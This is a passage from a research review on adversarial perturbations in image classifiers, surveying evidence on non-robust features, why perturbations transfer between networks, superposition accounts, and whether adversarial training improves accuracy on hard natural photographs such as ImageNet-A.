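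Another result in the table fits poorly with Ilyas and colleagues' account. With ordinary PGD and the l-infinity limit, Nakkiran's new network did better on the shifted labels (40.4%) than on the true ones (23.7%), so it had relied more on shapes than on perturbations. In the original experiment, the network relied more on perturbations. Networks can learn from non-robust features when robust ones indicate a different label, but whether they rely more on the non-robust features depends on the details of the attack and the training.

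Nakkiran also showed by example that vulnerability can arise without any brittle pattern in the data. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with a little random noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every value by 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image, because fitting the wrong labels requires it to classify nearly identical images differently. After one pass through the training data, before it had fit the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

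### How common are the bugs?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimated how many ordinary PGD perturbations are like those Nakkiran built deliberately. The researchers trained four more ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and measured how much each perturbation changed their combined output. They divided this change by the usual difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' output about as much as switching to an image of the other class would, and a score near 0 means it is specific to the source model.

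When perturbations were limited to 3 levels, 39.6% of those that fooled the source model scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels. So bugs are common in weak attacks but almost absent at the strengths typical of transfer studies. This agrees with the older finding that the faintest perturbations transfer poorly.

The score measures transfer between training runs, so it can't prove that transfer comes from features of the data. A separate test gives that explanation some independent support. The researchers randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the perturbed images, as they had done with the training photographs. A network should still recognize a real feature after such changes. Ordinary PGD perturbations still produced the attacker's class 95.1% of the time. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and the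 network went back to the correct class for 85.7% of them.

A change in training can also reduce the bugs without removing the brittle features. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that small changes to its weights raise the loss only slightly. At a limit of 3 levels, it lowered the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%. But altering the features that the networks share still took an average change of about 3 levels, compared with about 13 for an adversarially trained network.

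### Faint traces of visible patterns

In the version with random labels, a new network could still learn from robust features, a weakness that Goh (2019) tried to measure in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A small perturbation can make a dog's shape very slightly more catlike, though it can't turn it into a cat's. Suppose a shape feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature at first has no relation to the label. After the attack, pictures labelled "cat" score 0.1 higher on average than before, and those labelled "dog" score 0.1 lower. A new network could learn about shape, a robust feature, from this small difference.

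Goh took ten simple features, whose resistance to perturbations he could calculate exactly, from a robust linear classifier. He trained another linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only these features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Robust features therefore account for at least a quarter of the network's accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. The true share may be higher, since a deep network could use more complicated robust features. Ilyas and colleagues' own control fits this estimate. When they computed perturbations towards random classes on a robust model, the new network reached 25.2%.

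With the fixed rule, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Under this rule, the shapes point so strongly to the wrong class that a faint trace of the right one makes no difference. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

### Later repetitions

Several groups have repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, did so with a WideResNet, a broader version of the ResNet design, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* did so with a ResNet-50:

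| Study | Perturbations | Random labels | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | l2 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Nakkiran | l2, larger limit | – | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran | l-infinity | – | 23.7% |
| Kumano and colleagues | l2 | 77.1% | 42.8% |
| Kumano and colleagues | l-infinity | 77.2% | 51.5% |
| *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |

These results are all well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the basic finding is secure, but the size of the effect is uncertain because accuracy under the fixed rule varies from 24% to 52%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also confirmed Nakkiran's result. Training on perturbations built not to transfer gave 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule. All these studies trained ordinary classifiers, so they don't show whether the same patterns would help a network trained for another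 purpose.

Kumano and colleagues also tried perturbations that change only a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, a network trained on these still reached 54.9% accuracy, although such changes look nothing like a texture. With the fixed rule, accuracy fell to 16.8%.

### Why can a network learn from perturbations?

Kumano and colleagues worked out mathematically why the relabelling experiment succeeds, for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. They assume that the training images, treated as long lists of numbers, are nearly perpendicular to one another. An earlier theorem says that such a network, after enough training, classifies a new image *z* by the sign of

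$$s(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the values of corresponding pixels and adding up the products, which measures how similar *z* is to the training image *x*ₙ. The weights λₙ are all positive, so the network in effect adds up the similarity of *z* to every cat and subtracts its similarity to every dog.

To raise this score as fast as possible, an attacker adds a small multiple of the sum of λₙ*y*ₙ*x*ₙ. A perturbation towards "cat" is therefore a faint blend of all the cat photographs minus all the dog photographs. It contains information from the whole training set, though it may look like noise.

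When a new network learns from perturbed and relabelled photographs, its score has two parts:

$$s_{\text{new}}(z) = \left(\text{effect of the mislabelled photographs}\right) + \varepsilon\,\frac{s(z)}{\left\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n \right\rVert}$$

The second part has the same sign as the first network's score, so both networks give the same answer if the second part is larger than the first. With random labels, the second part is usually larger. The photographs have no consistent relation to their new labels, so their effects largely cancel, but every perturbation points towards its own new label, so the perturbations' effects add up. For a test image slightly similar to all *N* training images, the first part is at most of the order of 1/*N* and the second is of the order of 1/√*N*. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common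 with the rest.

Under this theory, networks should be able to learn from perturbations even when random noise replaces the photographs. Kumano and colleagues added perturbations to images of pure noise and trained networks on the result. These networks reached up to 33.2% accuracy on handwritten digits and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, without having seen any images of digits or clothes in training. On CIFAR-10, they did no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that noise and natural photographs are too different for a network to apply what it learned from one to the other.

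Some of the assumptions are far from practice. The theorem allows only perturbations that shrink as the training set grows. For a set the size of CIFAR-10, they must be roughly 200 times smaller than usual, ignoring constants. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops this limit and the requirement that images be nearly perpendicular. It assumes instead that the hidden layer is so wide that training barely changes any single weight. A perturbation is then still a weighted sum of the training images plus a remainder, with more weight on images similar to the one under attack. The new network agrees with the original on a test image if the image is far enough from both decision boundaries and the main terms of the two networks' scores have the same sign. Using images with more pixels always makes agreement easier to achieve, while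 larger perturbations, more training images and longer training help only up to a point.

If a perturbation is mostly a sum of training images, it hardly depends on a network's starting weights. Two networks trained on the same photographs would then have nearly the same perturbations, which would transfer between them. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models were almost perpendicular, but under this theory they would be similar. Kumano and colleagues also point out that the theory for wide networks covers only patterns in the raw pixels. Deep networks build more abstract features from them.

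The theory also provides little evidence about brittleness. A network could learn visible shapes from a faint blend of cat photographs, which is the leakage that Goh measured, and Kumano and colleagues do not consider whether the features in a perturbation are robust. Their theorem for nearly perpendicular images assumes random labels. To extend it to reversed labels, the two-class version of the fixed rule, they must assume that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. The theory thus explains how perturbations come to contain class information, but the evidence that this information is brittle still comes from the fixed-rule experiments.

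## What else could make perturbations transfer?

Most rival explanations of transfer refine the shared-feature account rather than contradict it. The closest to a contradiction is evidence that the patterns in perturbations are of little use to networks trained without labels. The superposition account attributes the weakness to how networks store features, which implies that perturbations and hard photographs fool networks for different reasons. Other results show that the same perturbations can fool different networks whatever their internal features are, and that two models can learn from the same data without being fooled by the same perturbations.

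### Networks trained for other purposes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns in perturbations also help networks that learn without labels. They used three such training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to describe two altered copies of one photograph alike and different photographs differently. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise. The team then kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

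They built two versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, much as Ilyas and colleagues had, one for robust features and one for non-robust features taken from a supervised classifier. For each of four training objectives, including supervised training, they divided the accuracy from training on each version by the accuracy from training on ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues, who used only supervised training, had found only a small difference, with accuracies of 85.4% for robust features and 82.3% for non-robust ones.

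A ratio of 0.307 is low but not zero. For contrastive learning, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.433. The contrastive network classified about 78.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, so a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 34%, well above chance.

Part of the gap may come from how Li and colleagues built the two versions. They let the robust images move any distance from their starting pictures, so these came to look like the labelled class. They kept the non-robust images within an l2 distance of 0.5, so these still looked like unrelated pictures. Training without labels does little to make a network use a faint pattern when the rest of the picture shows something else.

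But networks can learn faint patterns without labels if the patterns come from the same kind of training. Li and colleagues also computed perturbations on the label-free networks, starting from random noise, and trained new networks on the results. These were the accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Perturbations from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
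| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each kind of perturbation was most useful to a network trained with the same objective, though masked-image perturbations were almost exactly as useful to a contrastive network. With contrastive perturbations that started from photographs instead of noise, a contrastive network still reached 41.8%, while a supervised network reached 22.2%.

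Perturbations transferred well among a supervised ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the architecture was the same. The loss used for the attack also matters. Perturbations that raised the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a simpler attack that pushed the network's representation of the image away from the original reduced it to 33.2%. Attacking a supervised network's classification loss reduced its accuracy to 0.8%. Some of the poor transfer between objectives therefore comes from attacks that are badly suited to the task, and Li and colleagues accept that the division between objectives is not absolute.

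"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This contradicts a broad reading of Ilyas and colleagues, in which these features would be useful for almost any visual task, but not their definition, which requires only that a feature agree with the label. Two supervised classifiers could still share a perturbation because both learned the same shortcut. Most of the perturbation benchmarks used supervised classifiers as both source and target, so the finding doesn't undermine Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of those results. It suggests that perturbations from a supervised ResNet-50 would transfer less well to a model such as DINOv3, which learned its features without labels.

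### Interference between stored features

A network in superposition represents each feature as a direction in its internal space, and it has too many features for all the directions to be perpendicular. Stevinson and colleagues describe the consequence with a formula for how strongly feature *j* appears to be present:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Here *h* is the network's internal state, *v*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *a*ⱼ is how strongly the input really contains that feature. The sum is the interference from every other active feature, each of which raises or lowers the reading in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with *v*ⱼ.

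Suppose 100 other features overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1 each, half of them positively and half negatively. If an ordinary photograph fully activates five of them, the interference is at most 0.5, and usually less because the signs partly cancel. An attacker can shift all 100 by 0.1, each in whichever direction raises the cat reading. Together these shifts add 1 to the reading, as much as a fully active cat feature. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels instead of features.

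Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with an artificial task. Each input contains some numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. Because this rule is known exactly, they could check that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. The input passes through a hidden layer that can have fewer units than there are classes, for example two units for seven classes. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer units, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations PGD found were close to those the theory predicts, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

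They then varied how the inputs of different classes occurred together in the training data, and tried perturbations from one network on others trained from different starting weights:

| Inputs of different classes | Arrangement of features in separate networks | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Varies freely | 5% |
| Active in fixed pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Active together with their neighbours in a ring | Almost identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

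Features that are often active together would interfere constantly if they overlapped, so training pushes them apart. As the data impose more of these constraints, fewer arrangements of the features remain possible. If two networks' arrangements differ only by a rotation, their features overlap by the same amounts, and the same perturbation works best on both.

This result is compatible with the shared-feature account, because changing the arrangement also meant changing the data. When neighbouring classes are active together, the inputs of one class carry some information about the others, and two networks could both learn to use it. With independent inputs, networks were still vulnerable, but rarely to the same perturbations. The experiment therefore shows that compression alone can make a network vulnerable, but high transfer also required structure in the data that both networks learned.

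The evidence from image classifiers is more about the form of perturbations than about whether they transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack that turns a truck into a car would affect the scores of the other eight classes. With two units in the layer, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network labeled only 58.7% of photographs correctly. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89.3% but the correlation was only 0.16. In networks without the narrow layer, strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79. Networks trained from different starting weights had very similar overlaps, as transfer would require, but the main experiments did not measure whether perturbations transferred between them.

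### What superposition implies for hard photographs

Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once. An attacker succeeds by activating combinations of features that, according to Stevinson and colleagues, never occur in natural data. On this account, a hard photograph must usually fool a network for a different reason, such as a misleading background, even if both kinds of failure transfer.

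Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer some evidence for the difference between ordinary and perturbed images. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. In the network's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images perturbed with PGD activated 351. But images perturbed with the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. In Su and colleagues' study, single-step perturbations transferred at least as well as iterative ones, so a large increase in active features can't be necessary for transfer.

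Small networks provide more direct evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to store 100 features in 20 units and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. No one can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier, so they could not test how changing it would affect the ResNet-18's vulnerability.

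They also suggest a different reading of the relabelling experiment. If a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that happen to interfere, a new network could learn the real task from that mixture, even if the data contained no special brittle patterns. They did not test this reading, and the accuracies from relabelling fit both readings equally well.

The prediction about hard photographs is also untested. A simple check would be to count active features on ImageNet-A, where the theory implies a count closer to that for ordinary photographs than to that for PGD. The count could still be high, because ImageNet-A differs a good deal from ImageNet's own photographs, and an object in a strange setting might activate an unusual combination of features even without an attack.

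### Networks that compute nearly the same function

Two networks may process an image quite differently inside and still give the same answer to every input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that such networks share every failure caused by a change to the input. Let the first network turn an image *x* into internal features φ(*x*) and compute its output as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. The second network's features are the first network's after an invertible transformation, *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*), and its weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*. For any perturbation δ, the second network's output is

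$$\tilde f(x+\delta) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot \left(Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)\right) = w \cdot Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)$$

The transformation cancels, so the perturbation does exactly the same damage to both.

*Q* doesn't cancel when an attacker changes the internal features directly. Adding δ to the features changes the first network's output by *w* · δ but the second one's by *w* · *Q*δ. If *Q* is a random rotation of 512 features, as many as in the last layer of a ResNet-18, the effect on the second network is on average about 3.5% as large, and it is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help them.

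Gupta and colleagues tested perturbations of pixels and of internal features on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For 20 images of one class, they computed a single perturbation to make networks assign all of them to another chosen class. They computed it on one, three, five or seven source networks and tested it on the rest, counting only the chosen class as a success. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Feature perturbations worked on the source networks but rarely on others. The exceptions were mostly in the first layer, where differences between networks have had the least chance to build up.

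These attacks were strong, with l-infinity limits ranging from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels. All ten networks had the same design and training data, so they would also have shared non-robust features. The experiment supports the distinction between changing the input and changing the internal features, but it can't show whether pixel perturbations transfer because of shared features or for another reason.

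The proof also covers unaltered photographs, since networks that compute the same function misclassify the same ones. Real networks compute only approximately the same function. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one ResNet-18 but almost never fooled another, so even two networks of the same design differ near ordinary photographs. The proof also doesn't explain why separately trained networks should agree on perturbed images, which they never saw in training. Shared features are one possible reason. Another is a common arrangement of features in superposition, because rotating the features in the small synthetic networks doesn't change their output for any input.

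Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They started from MNIST digits and moved in a straight line until a model's classification changed. In the direction of an attack, a small neural network's boundary was at an average l2 distance of 1.64 from the starting digit, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. Their perturbations had a size of 5, enough to cross both. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together, relative to their distance from the starting digit, in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit of another class. So the boundaries were close in many more directions than the ones attackers use, at least on this easy task.

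They also looked for perturbations of the same digit that were perpendicular to each other and each fooled the source model. Between two networks without convolutions, they found about 44 per digit, of which 25 transferred. Between two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only 2 transferred. When two models learn similar functions, an attacker thus has many ways to fool both, but the number depends on the models' design.

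### A perturbation for any two accurate classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that two accurate classifiers must share some perturbations, whatever features they use. They assume that a generator *g* makes every image from *d* random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, and that a small change to these numbers changes the image only slightly.

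In the simplest case, *g* stretches distances by a factor of at most *L*. If the two classifiers disagree on a share *q* of the images, and no class covers more than a share ½ − *q*, then

$$P(\text{one change of size} \le \eta \text{ alters both answers}) \ \ge\ 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2q$$

With η = 2*L* and 5% disagreement, the right-hand side is about 0.73, so at least 73% of images have a perturbation of that size that changes both models' answers.

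The proof uses a property of bell curves in many dimensions. If a region contains half of the points, at least 97.7% of all points are inside it or within a distance of 2 from it. With 100 random numbers, a point is typically about 10 from the centre, so a distance of 2 is fairly short. At least half of all images are ones that neither classifier calls a cat, so most images that both call a cat must have a close neighbour that neither does. The difference between the two images is the shared perturbation.

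An attacker who uses only one of the classifiers may not find this perturbation. In Mahmood and colleagues' experiments on ViT and BiT, attacks on one model often missed perturbations that fooled both. The guaranteed sizes are also large. In Fawzi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the corresponding theorem for a single classifier guaranteed that a quarter of images could be changed to another class with perturbations of at most 10% of the image's l2 size, but 0.02% was enough for an ordinary Wide ResNet. Something other than this geometry must explain why real networks are so much more fragile than the theorem guarantees.

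Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for any classifier, including a person, so if small changes don't fool people, real photographs can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and driven by very many random numbers. The theorem is therefore compatible with the shared-feature account but is weak evidence for a rival. It shows that some shared perturbations could exist without shared features, but it doesn't show that the ones attackers find are of this kind.

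### The same data without the same perturbations

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case where two models learn from the same images but don't share perturbations. They first trained two classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One was linear, so it could only add up weighted pixel values, and the other was quadratic, so it could also use products of two pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of perturbations transferred between them.

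They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel reveals the digit by itself, so the linear model can't use them. The quadratic model can, because the product of the two is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool. A standard attack on the digit's strokes fooled the linear model, while changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, and an attacker had to combine the two to fool both.

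This refutes the idea that accurate but fragile models trained on the same data always share perturbations. It supports the shared-feature account, under which transfer depends on which features the models use. It also shows that a guarantee like Fawzi and colleagues' may be little help to an attacker in practice, because a perturbation that fools both models exists here, but attacking either one alone doesn't find it. The marking is artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

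A second experiment on the unmarked digits shows that an attacker may not need a source model at all. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average 3 and the average 7, and used the difference between them as the perturbation. With an l2 size of 4, it had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
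| Neural network without convolutions | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The perturbation comes only from the data, so no quirk of a source model can explain these errors. This is strong evidence that models can share a weakness by learning the same pattern. The evidence that this pattern is a non-robust feature is weaker, because the other digit is faintly visible in some of the altered images.

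### Sharp minima and slightly robust source models

Some perturbations fool only the network they were made for, and the shape of the loss helps explain why. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls perturbations that hardly affect other training runs "bugs". It examined how the loss for the wrong class changes when a perturbed image moves a little in random directions. It found a sharp minimum around a bug, so a slight movement is enough to undo the attack. The loss around perturbations that also affect other networks was about as smooth as around an ordinary photograph. The sharp minimum around a bug resembles the small pocket of wrong answers that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16 and in no other model.

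Bugs disappear at different perturbation sizes in different networks. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they almost vanished at a limit of 8 levels. For an adversarially trained one, they still made up 36.6% of successful perturbations at that limit and fell to 3.5% only at 32 levels. Attacks seem to exploit shared features once the limit is large enough to change them, and the robust network's features require larger perturbations to change. Sharpness therefore complements the shared-feature account, because it explains only the perturbations that don't transfer.

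A little adversarial training can make a model's perturbations transfer better. This seems at first to be a problem for the account that non-robust features cause transfer, because a model that relies on them less should be a worse source. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) gave ResNet-50s different amounts of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested their perturbations on ordinary networks of other designs. Training against perturbations with an l2 size of about 1/16 gave the best results. The gain was slight for untargeted attacks and disappeared with more robustness. It was large for targeted attacks, because perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had hardly ever produced the chosen class.

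This may still fit the account, because the attacks in the test had an l2 limit of 2, while the best source model had trained against a limit of only 1/16. A feature that withstands a change of 1/16 can still fail under a change of 2. Slight adversarial training probably removes the most fragile features, many of them specific to one network, and leaves features that are more widely shared but still fail under the larger attacks.

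Springer and colleagues checked how widely such features are shared. Using Ilyas and colleagues' method for removing brittle features, they rebuilt each CIFAR-10 test image to match the original only in the features of one chosen network. A separately trained, ordinary ResNet-50 classified 58.3% of the rebuilt images correctly when the chosen network was also ordinary, and 79.9% when the chosen network had been adversarially trained against perturbations of size 1/16. The figure fell to 56.3% when the chosen network had been trained against much larger perturbations, of size 1.

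They also propose that many non-robust features are small parts of things people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than unrelated quirks of the dataset. To test this, they trained a network on perturbed images relabelled by the fixed rule, then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the network should have done no better than chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it was right on 22% to 24% of the images, compared with their figure of about 11% for chance. On CIFAR-10, it scored only 11% to 14%, compared with 10% for chance, so the overlap there is small.

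### Do fooled models give the same wrong answer?

The same perturbation can make two models give different wrong answers. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, by Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, examines this effect. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists the paper.

Two models can give different wrong answers even when an attack exploits a feature they share. Suppose two classifiers both rely on the same faint cat texture, and an untargeted attack erases it from a photograph of a cat. If the first classifier's second-ranked class was "dog" and the second's was "fox", they will give different wrong answers for the same reason. A targeted attack is more informative because it adds patterns of one particular class. If both models rely on those patterns, both should predict that class.

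Targeted perturbations often transfer between networks of the same design, as Nakkiran found when he tried ordinary ones on a second ResNet-18. Between different designs, the plain targeted attacks of Liu and colleagues and of Springer and colleagues almost always failed to transfer, although untargeted ones succeeded. This may be because the features that indicate a specific wrong class are less widely shared than the weaknesses that cause misclassification in general, or because plain attacks are bad at finding those features. The best targeted attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark transfer far more often, even across designs, which supports the second explanation.

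Two models can also agree on a wrong answer because some classes look alike. Cats look more like dogs than like trucks, so almost any disturbance of a cat picture is more likely to produce "dog" than "truck". If two CIFAR-10 models chose at random among the nine wrong classes, they would agree 11% of the time, but similarity between classes raises that rate. A fair test would compare the models' agreement on perturbed images with how often they give the same wrong answer to unaltered photographs of the same class.

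## Do non-robust features also cause failures on unaltered photographs?

Non-robust features may cause some failures on unaltered photographs, but there is little evidence that they cause most of them. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on these features, yet it has not clearly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A and has often reduced it substantially. Many failures on ImageNet-A have causes that people can see, such as a small object against a distracting background. The most direct evidence that non-robust features mislead models on ordinary photographs comes from a 2026 study, which lacks a control that would rule out a simpler explanation.

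### The case for a common cause

In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues in *Distill*, two researchers argued that non-robust features were a special case of a familiar problem, in which models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations. These are patterns that accompany a label in the training data but have little to do with what the object is. On this view, hard photographs and adversarial perturbations expose the same weakness, although a photograph can break a correlation by accident, while an attacker searches for the change that breaks it most thoroughly.

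Their main example concerns frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry large shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while narrow, high-frequency waves carry fine detail. In one experiment, researchers trained and tested models on ImageNet photographs using an extreme filter that removed all but the high frequencies. The filtered photographs look plain grey to people, but the models classified 50% of them correctly.

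The two critics did not expect adversarial training to solve the problem. It made models more resistant to middle- and high-frequency disturbances but less resistant to low-frequency ones. Accuracy on pictures with artificial fog, for example, fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. They concluded that adversarially trained models still rely on superficial patterns, though different ones.

Ilyas and colleagues largely agreed. They said the frequency experiment fitted their finding that models use any helpful pattern, even one that people can't make sense of, and that more such patterns would strengthen their case. They added that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would lose, not as a sign that the models were using something real in the data.

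The exchange did not settle whether such patterns cause mistakes on unaltered photographs. The 50% figure shows that high frequencies contain useful information, but the models in that experiment were trained on nothing else. A pattern that predicts the label so well should help a classifier on most ordinary pictures.

The argument for a common cause also covers superficial correlations other than non-robust features. For example, a classifier may learn to associate shovels with snow, but no faint perturbation can turn snow into grass. Adversarial training discourages a model from using patterns that a small change can reverse, so it doesn't discourage this association. Adversarial training can therefore test whether non-robust features cause failures on photographs, but not whether superficial correlations in general do.

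### Adversarial training and ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the first such test. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%, or about 37 fewer correctly classified photographs out of 7,500.

A model that is right only 2% of the time can't do much worse, so we can learn little from the small drop about how much harm adversarial training does. But a benefit would still be visible, and other changes in training did produce one. Covering part of each training image raised accuracy to 4.4%, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, raised it to 7.3%. The selection of photographs should also have favoured the robust model, because the filter kept those that fool ordinary ResNet-50s. A model that had learned very different features should have got more of them right by luck alone.

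Stronger models remove the floor. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested the same architectures with normal and with adversarial training. Their robust models really do resist attack. The largest ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, still classified 60.1% of photographs correctly under perturbations of up to 4 levels. The last column of the table gives results on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. In each cell, the first figure is for normal training and the second for adversarial training:

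| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, large | 84.3% / 78.1% | 41.3% / 14.1% | 53.5% / 59.4% |
| Swin, base | 83.4% / 76.8% | 35.8% / 13.1% | 46.6% / 53.5% |
| XCiT, large | 83.0% / 75.1% | 36.2% / 8.8% | 46.2% / 49.0% |
| ViT, base | 75.8% / 73.4% | 11.4% / 8.9% | 32.8% / 50.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% / 72.4% | 6.4% / 5.4% | 40.5% / 47.2% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A for every model in the table. (The one exception among their pairs was ResNet-50, which rose from 0.1% to 2.6%. That is almost certainly because the filter had removed nearly every photograph that the standard ResNet-50 gets right.)

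A general drop in accuracy could explain much of these losses, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and small differences there go with large differences on ImageNet-A. Among the normally trained ConvNeXts, the smallest is 1.1 points behind the largest on ordinary photographs but 10 points behind on ImageNet-A. The robust base ViT scores about the same as a smaller, normally trained ViT, which got 74.4% on ordinary photographs and 8.8% on ImageNet-A. The losses therefore don't prove that robust features are worse for hard photographs in particular. But if non-robust features caused most failures on ImageNet-A, removing them should have more than made up for the general drop, and accuracy there fell instead.

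The gains on ImageNet-R show that adversarial training helps with some unperturbed pictures. Cartoons and drawings keep an object's shape but change its texture, so Liu and colleagues think the gains suggest that robust models rely more on shape. They also found that robust models need less fine detail to recognize a picture. Neither trait helps with unusual objects and viewpoints, where the texture is real but the object or viewpoint is unfamiliar.

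Newer results are similar. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared methods meant to make models more robust to unfamiliar images, and all the ResNet-50s it tested scored between 1.2% and 4.2% on ImageNet-A. One method replaces the textures of training photographs with those of paintings, so that the network learns to depend less on texture. It raised accuracy on test images altered in the same way to 59%, far above the other methods, but accuracy on ImageNet-A was only 2.0% to 2.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the same method raised ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

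AdvProp adds perturbed images to a model's ordinary training data but keeps separate internal statistics for each kind, so that the perturbed images don't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that AdvProp raised the ImageNet-A accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 38.1% to 44.7%. Mao and colleagues report a smaller rise for ResNet-50, from 2.8% to 3.5%. AdvProp's results are the best evidence for the view that non-robust features matter on hard photographs. However, AdvProp is meant to improve general accuracy, so the gain may come from more varied training rather than from weaker reliance on non-robust features.

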